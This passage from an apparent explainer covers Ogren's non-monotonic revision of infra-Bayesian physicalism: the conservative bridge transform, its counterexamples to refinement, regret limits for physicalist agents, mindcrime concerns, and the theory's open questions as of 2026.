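So the repair stops the theory from forcing monstrous trades on every hypothesis, but worst-case reasoning can still produce them. This fits Kosoy's reply to Matolcsi that the trouble comes from very wide Knightian uncertainty. It also means that the moral consequences that used to depend on the transform now depend on the choice of hypotheses.

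The prior can also reduce the certainty of a single hypothesis. Ogren proves that any mixture of computationalist hypotheses is itself a computationalist hypothesis. An agent can therefore give a weight of 0.99 to a hypothesis with nothing in the quarks and 0.01 to one in which they run the unwanted program. Leaving the machine off then has an expected loss of 0.02, and turning it on still has a loss of 1. In general, the agent turns the machine on only if the weight on the second hypothesis is greater than 0.99. A Bayesian would give the same answer, which no prior could produce with the 2021 transform.

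### What Ogren proves

Ogren's main results concern how the new transform fits the new definition of a hypothesis. Proposition 2 states that the conservative bridge transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis once the agent drops the physical states. Ogren proves this by checking that the set satisfies Condition 2 after the substitutions, and that it still does after taking the hull, the boundary and the smaller contributions.

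Proposition 3 states that applying the transform again changes nothing. To apply it to a belief that already concerns pairs (y, α), the agent treats α itself as the physical state and computes a new set, β, of universes compatible with it. The proof has two parts:

- β can't contain an element outside α. If it did, the agent could swap y for that element and get a pair in which the correct universe lies outside α, which Condition 1 forbids.
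- If β is smaller than α, its weight can move up to α, because Condition 2 guarantees that the liberal belief allows β = α.

The maximal contributions therefore all have β = α, and the agent gets back the belief it started with. The liberal transform fails this test on exactly the beliefs that were excluded in 2021. If the agent starts out certain that a program doesn't run, the liberal transform adds the possibility that it does.

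The new transform can therefore produce every computationalist hypothesis. Given any such hypothesis, one can use the possible values of α as the physical states, and the transform returns the hypothesis unchanged. However, this does not show that the descriptions that produce these hypotheses would look like physics.

Ogren also shows that intersections and convex hulls of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist hypotheses. He counts this as weak evidence that the concept is natural. Kosoy had noted in her outline that the 2021 condition was not preserved under both operations, so the new definition has an advantage unrelated to ethics.

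Without the restriction on beliefs, there is no longer a reason to restrict the loss function. A selfish agent no longer has to judge a universe by the best-off copy of itself, as Kosoy and Appel had required. If one copy has a loss of 0 and another a loss of 10, the agent can assign the universe the average, 5, or the worst-off copy's loss, 10. It can also assign a loss of 6 to death after a bad first step and 10 to a second bad step, and so prefer to die. An AI acting for a user who would rather see the world end than become miserable can use the user's own losses, 10 for the end of the world and 90 for misery, whereas the 2021 theory replaced the 10 with 100. Every position in population ethics that the principle ruled out, including the ordinary total view, is available again.

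### Learning a fact can add a possibility

The conservative transform breaks both halves of the refinement rule, the one for more informative hypotheses and the one for finer physical descriptions. Kosoy and Appel had rejected the simpler repair because it had the same defect.

Ogren gives the counterexample for more informative hypotheses in a footnote. A program outputs 1 or 2, and there is only one physical state. Under the vague hypothesis, the agent has no idea which output is correct, while under the informed one, the output is certainly 1. The informed hypothesis is a subset of the vague one, so Proposition 2.9 would require its transform to be a subset of the vague hypothesis's transform.

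| Hypothesis | Possible pairs after the conservative transform | Does the program run? | Worst-case loss if running costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output unknown | (1, {1, 2}) and (2, {1, 2}) | no | 0 |
| Output is 1 | (1, {1}) | yes | 1 |

The pair (1, {1}) appears in the second row but not in the first. An agent that narrows its beliefs about mathematics therefore acquires a belief about which programs are running that it had previously excluded. The worst-case loss rises from 0 to 1, although the description of the physical world is the same in both rows. With the liberal transform, the loss is 1 in both rows because the vague hypothesis already allows for the program running.

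According to Ogren, the liberal result means that every combination of computations and physics is possible, whereas the conservative result amounts to confidence that the two are unconnected. The conservative result is a strong conclusion to draw from ignorance, because the vague hypothesis leaves the connection unspecified without giving any evidence that physics is independent of the program.

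### A finer description can overturn a coarse one

The computer with the dark screen and the memory chip is a counterexample to the other half of the rule.

| Description | Pairs that the hypothesis allows | Possible α after the conservative transform | Worst-case loss if running costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | (0, chip holds 0) and (1, chip holds 1) | {0} or {1} | 1 |
| Coarse | (0, dark) and (1, dark) | {0, 1} | 0 |

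Under the detailed description, the agent is certain that the program runs, but under the coarse one, it is certain that the program doesn't run. Proposition 2.10 would require the detailed belief to lie inside the coarse belief once the agent forgets about the chip. The detailed belief doesn't, because the only contribution the two beliefs share is the one with zero weight.

The problem arises only when the added details reveal a computation. If the finer description adds only the colour of the computer's case, the agent still concludes that the program isn't running.

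This defect isn't specific to Ogren's definition, because no transform could remove the monotonicity principle without it. If recording a program's output counts as running it, and finer descriptions can only narrow beliefs, then every coarse belief has to allow for every program running, which is how downward closure arose. The 2021 theory accepts both assumptions and so rules out certainty that a program isn't running, while the 2025 theory drops the rule about finer descriptions. Denying that a mere record counts as running, as Chalmers would, wouldn't help much, because one could replace the record in the argument with a hidden layer that goes through every step of the program. The remaining question is whether the defect matters.

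### Can the agent still learn?

The worry about learning is specific to the claim that an infra-Bayesian agent keeps its guarantees as long as its hypothesis is true, even if the hypothesis is incomplete.

The liberal transform extends this to computations. A description that leaves out the memory chip doesn't specify whether the program runs, so finding the chip doesn't make the description false. With the conservative transform, the same description implies that the program isn't running. If there is a chip, the description is false, and a guarantee that depends on its truth no longer applies. In the machine example, the agent expects a loss of 0.01 from leaving the machine off, but the actual loss is 1.01 if a hidden layer runs the unwanted program.

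The guarantee is at risk for agents that want some program not to run, which are the same agents that needed the repair. If an agent's loss instead obeys the monotonicity principle, its worst case always lies among the maximal contributions. Both transforms keep these, so they give the agent the same worst-case loss (leaving aside the complication about policies that depend on the agent's own code).

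Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle captures a fact about learning that remains true in the new version: an agent can learn that a program is running, but can't confidently learn that it isn't. She expects this to limit the provable frequentist guarantees, which are guarantees that hold whichever hypothesis is true, not just on average over the agent's prior.

A repeated version of the machine example shows how such a limit could arise. In every round, the machine offers a new unwanted program and a new harmless one, with the same losses as before. In world A, no programs run unseen. In world B, a hidden layer runs every unwanted program but none of the harmless ones. An agent cannot distinguish the two worlds by observation.

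| Action in a round | Regret in world A | Regret in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine off | 0 | 0.01 |
| Turn the machine on | 0.99 | 0 |

A successful learner brings its average regret close to zero over time, but here no agent can do this in both worlds. The best compromise is to turn the machine on in 1% of rounds, which gives an average regret of 0.0099 in each world, however long the agent runs. If the harmless program is worth 0.5 instead of 0.01, this regret rises to 0.25.

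Any agent with such a loss function has this limit, whichever transform it uses. An ordinary Bayesian that gives world B a low probability leaves the machine off and accepts a small expected regret. The example doesn't show whether losing refinement does further damage when the relevant programs *can* be found. Kosoy conjectures that refinement matters for learning, but nobody has proved it. To settle the question, someone would have to prove a regret bound for physicalist agents or show that one is impossible without refinement.

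Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Even the definition of regret is unsettled. In an ordinary learning problem, regret compares the agent with the best policy for its environment, but a physicalist agent is part of that environment and may have several copies or none.

Kosoy has sketched one possible definition. Her agent learns about mathematics by running computations, and relies on a prior for physics. She doesn't require it to learn which hypothesis about physics is true, because the physical world contains traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo. In her agent, a simulator runs whatever computations a learner requests, the learner uses the results to write a program, and a controller runs that program in contact with the outside world. The criterion requires the learner's loss to approach that of the best available policy as the computing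 time grows.

In the sketch, the learner also has to experiment by choosing some of its computations at random, because a worst-case adversary could otherwise make the computations behave differently at exactly the points the learner was going to check. The criterion accepts policies that are very close to a good one, because in a universe with enough copies of the agent, even rare random choices would happen somewhere.

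The hypotheses in this sketch obey the same two conditions as Ogren's, so the sketch already fits the non-monotonic version. But Kosoy doesn't specify the central quantity, which is how far the agent may fall short of the best policy, beyond saying that it is a function that should shrink to zero. She expects it to depend on the complexity of the true hypothesis and the computing power needed to test it. She also has to ignore the side effects of the learner's experiments, which hides a different drawback of removing the principle.

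### Fear of running harmful programs

In AI safety, "mindcrime" means harm that an AI does by running a suffering mind inside its own computations. Ogren sees it as an advantage of the theory that a physicalist agent cares about a person in the same way whether that person runs in a human brain, on a supercomputer, or in the agent's own thoughts. Under the monotonicity principle, this gave little protection against mindcrime, because the agent couldn't count the suffering person's existence as a loss. Without the principle, the agent can have a strong reason to avoid running such a mind.

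It can still reason about the person. Ogren points out that one can predict that an experience would be unpleasant without computing the whole experience. Suppose a program outputs a complete record of how the person would react to bad news, and a million records are possible. A rule of thumb might exclude all the cheerful ones and leave hundreds of thousands of possibilities in α. The universe would then have computed a fact about the person without running her whole reaction.

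This also weakens the objection that an agent makes a person exist by proving that she dies happy. The objection still applies if the program outputs only that fact. But if it outputs the full record of her life, the proof rules out some records and leaves most of her life undetermined. The loss function then has to specify how far α must narrow before there is a person whose suffering counts, and the theory has no rule for this.

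In a footnote, Ogren warns that fear of mindcrime may interfere with learning. An agent learns about computations by running them, and it may refuse to run the ones it most needs to know about. Suppose it wants to find out which of two treatments is better by simulating patients in detail. If the treatments help 50% and 60% of patients, an ordinary statistical test needs nearly 400 simulated patients for each treatment. If each simulated patient's suffering adds 1 to the loss and each real patient's recovery subtracts 1, choosing the better treatment for 1,000 real patients reduces the loss by about 100. The simulations add almost 800, so the agent doesn't do the study.

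That may well be the right decision, since doctors also reasonably refuse to run some experiments on people. But proofs that an agent learns usually assume that it can experiment as much as it likes, and an agent with these values can't. A monotone agent doesn't have this problem, because running another patient never increases its loss.

Ogren suggests that the agent may need to be made unconcerned about mindcrime on a single trusted computer. Kosoy's sketch does something similar, since it ignores both the physical side effects of what the simulator runs and the direct contribution of those programs to the loss. The exemption would let the agent experiment freely, but it would also restore the old indifference to suffering on that one machine. An AI that tested its plans by simulating people in detail on the trusted computer could again create a miserable world with each bad plan. Limiting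 the computer's size would cap the harm, but it would also cap how much the agent could learn.

### The state of the work by 2026

Ogren says that the revision makes a significant part of the 2021 work obsolete, especially its discussion of monotonicity. Other parts need checking. Several proofs in Yegreg's account of quantum mechanics use the principle, and Ogren lists a non-monotonic version as a topic for research. The results in that account depend on the worst case being the one with the least computation, which need not be true for an agent that would prefer having no copy of itself in a bad branch to having one.

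He also proposes treating bridge transforms axiomatically, by listing desirable properties and proving that exactly one transform has them. This might single out the conservative transform or lead to a better one. Because of the conflict over the memory chip, the list can't include both refinement and the ability to be certain that a program isn't running. A weaker form of refinement might be compatible with that ability. For example, the axioms could require that detail unrelated to any program, such as the colour of the computer's case, not change the agent's beliefs.

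Kosoy now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism. She says it rejects physicalism in one respect, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless unless it comes with beliefs about mathematics. The new name doesn't affect the definitions or the theorems.

Public progress on the open questions has been slow. In May 2026, the only post listed under Ogren's name was *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. The newest posts listed for Kosoy, by then research lead at a group called CORAL, announced two papers from April and June 2025, *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* and *Ambiguous Online Learning*. Both papers are about learners that are separate from what they learn about, so neither provides the regret bound still missing for physicalist agents.
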